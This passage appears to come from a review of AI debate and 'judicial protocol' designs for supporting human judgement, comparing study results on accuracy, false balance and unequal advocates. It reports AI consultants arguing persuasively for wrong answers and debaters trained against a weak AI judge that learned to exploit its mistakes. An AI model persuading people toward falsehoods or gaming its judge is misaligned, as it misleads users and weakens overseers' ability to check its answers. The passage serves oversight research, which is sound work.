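Debate beat consultancy in the COVID-19 experiment partly because the consultant argued for the wrong answer in about half of the sessions. This design makes sense for testing supervision, where nobody knows whether the AI is honest, but people seldom choose an adviser that is wrong about half the time.

Rahman and colleagues also report the results separately for consultants who argued for right and wrong answers. Pooling them gives the following, in percent of right answers:

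| Consultant argued for | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer (218 sessions) | 62 | 84 |
| The wrong answer (230 sessions) | 61 | 37 |

The consultant pulled people about equally far in both directions. If *p* is the share of cases in which it argues for the right answer, and people react in the same way whatever *p* is, then:

accuracy with a consultant = 84*p* + 37(1 − *p*)

This equals the 70.1 percent reached with debate when *p* is about 0.70. People would get about 75 percent right with a consultant that is right 80 percent of the time, and about 79 percent with one that is right 90 percent of the time. They would probably trust a better consultant more, which would help them when it was right and hurt them when it was wrong.

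Carro and colleagues also put their questions to AI models that had been given no false beliefs and had not yet seen a debate. Five commercial models answered between 85 and 93 percent correctly. Someone who copied the weakest model's answers would have scored about 27 percentage points higher than the average person who read a debate. Neither experiment included people who received only an AI's best answer, so the experiments do not show that debate beats an ordinary adviser that is usually right.

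There is still a case for debate when the adviser's track record is unknown, or when the person needs to understand the dispute as well as get the right answer. For everyday decisions with a reliable AI, debate could reduce errors if people used it only for doubtful cases. To test this, researchers would need to give one group the AI's answers and another group debates between two copies of the same AI, using a set of questions that the AI gets wrong as often as it does in normal use.

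### The judicial protocol

Federico Cabitza's group in Milan, whose work on friction for doctors appeared earlier, has a version for professionals called the judicial protocol. The doctor acts as a judge and sees a case for each of two diagnoses, with no recommendation. Fregosi and Cabitza, in *A Frictional Design Approach*, first planned to test it on 30 sentences that might be hate speech. Each sentence would appear with an argument that it was hate speech in a red box and an argument that it was not in a blue box.

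In *From Oracular to Judicial*, Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues (2025) asked eight spine surgeons and eight radiologists to look for fractures in 18 difficult X-rays. The doctors first made their own diagnosis for each X-ray. They then saw two versions of the image, one highlighting areas that suggested a fracture and the other highlighting areas that suggested there was none. After seeing both, they could change their diagnosis.

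Overall accuracy was not meaningfully worse than before. Experienced doctors improved significantly on complex cases (p = 0.045), while less experienced doctors did not become significantly more accurate. Cabitza and colleagues suggest that interpreting two opposed images may have overloaded the less experienced doctors. Fregosi adds in *How to Explain in XAI?* that these doctors became somewhat more confident, and that 57 percent of all participants rated the support useful.

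This is weak evidence for the protocol. Every doctor looked at each X-ray twice, and no group took a second look without the highlighted images, so the second look alone might explain the improvement. The study also had no group that got an ordinary recommendation. With 16 doctors and separate tests for different levels of experience and difficulty, a result with a p-value of 0.045 could easily be due to chance.

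A follow-up study, described in Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza's *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, is meant to fill that last gap. It uses ten cases adapted from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, five with an ordinary recommendation and five with arguments for two diagnoses. Some participants get both arguments from one system, while others see two rival systems each defend a diagnosis, which might look more like a normal disagreement between experts. Participants also rate how much the system steered them, how much the decisions felt like their own, and how responsible they felt. The researchers were still collecting data when they described the study in 2025.

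Fregosi and colleagues expect the ordinary recommendation to produce more accurate diagnoses, and the judicial protocol to give doctors a stronger sense that the decision is theirs. The design may not measure this trade-off between accuracy and autonomy well. The ordinary system is right 80 percent of the time, or in four of five cases, so over-reliance can be measured on only one case per participant. Everyone also uses the ordinary system first, as they acknowledge, so practice or tiredness could affect the results for the judicial protocol. And the farming cooperative trial showed that feeling a decision is one's own is a poor measure of influence.

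### False balance

Presenting both sides equally can make a settled question seem open, which critics of journalism call false balance. If an X-ray plainly shows no fracture, a display that always includes an argument for one gives the doctor a reason for doubt that isn't in the image. Fregosi writes that the justifications in the judicial protocol are "not necessarily factual" and that the designers build them to persuade.

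The debate experiments did not test this directly. Rahman and colleagues filtered out claims whose false version would have seemed implausible, so few of the questions could have had obvious answers. But their results suggest how false balance could do harm. After a debate, mainstream judges gave up about 13 percent of their right answers and corrected about 43 percent of their wrong ones. If people always switched at those rates, debate would improve accuracy only when fewer than about 76 percent of first answers were right. On a question that 95 percent of people get right, debate would reduce accuracy to about 85 percent.

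People would probably hold on to obvious answers more firmly than this, and the side arguing for the wrong answer would have less material for its case. Most of the AI judges in Carro and colleagues' experiments got a high share of answers right at the start, and the judges' results show no clear pattern. GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 percent after reading debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 percent, which could be due to chance. The small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72 to 48 percent, a drop too large to be due to chance.

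Evaluative AI is less prone to false balance because the evidence it shows can be lopsided. In the house-price task, every feature could favour the same price band. Designers of a debate could similarly show the judge the AI's probability for each answer, or let a debater concede. But a display that accurately shows how lopsided the evidence is comes close to giving a recommendation, as it did for the people who all chose the wrong price band. Hiding the imbalance to stop people from deferring withholds the information that would help them most when the AI is right.

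### Unequal advocates

Debate may favour the better advocate rather than the truth. Both experiments with human judges used two copies of the same model, so neither side had a more capable debater. Outside the laboratory, a company's AI sales agent might argue against a weaker AI that the customer can afford.

Even when two models are equally capable, one may argue more convincingly, because some false positions are easier to defend than the truth. Fregosi and Cabitza warn that the judicial protocol could mislead people if the wrong explanation seems more convincing. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, language models arguing for the truth had almost no advantage with people who were unsure of their own answer, and those are the people most likely to ask for help.

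Carro and colleagues found signs of a similar problem when several copies of one AI model judged a debate together. In panels of three, an AI that was the only one with the right answer gave it up in 25.8 percent of cases, while an AI that was the only one with a wrong answer corrected it in only 17.7 percent. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern. The researchers had instructed the AIs to hold true or false general beliefs, so the result may reflect how firmly the AIs followed those instructions, and it may not apply to people.

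Human judges also could not easily recognise the wrong side by its methods. In the COVID-19 experiment, two AI models rated the tactics that consultants and debaters used. Consultants who argued for wrong answers relied mainly on conflicting evidence, and did so nearly as often as those who argued for right answers. Both sides rarely appealed to emotion.

Greater persuasive skill may still help judges reach the right answer if both sides have it. According to the review by Carro and colleagues, Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate when both debaters were optimised to persuade. When Wells and colleagues trained debaters against a weaker AI judge in 2026, accuracy on mathematical problems rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. An experiment with human judges could separate the effects of skill and truth by pairing a strong model with a weak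 one and having the strong model argue for the wrong answer in half of the debates.
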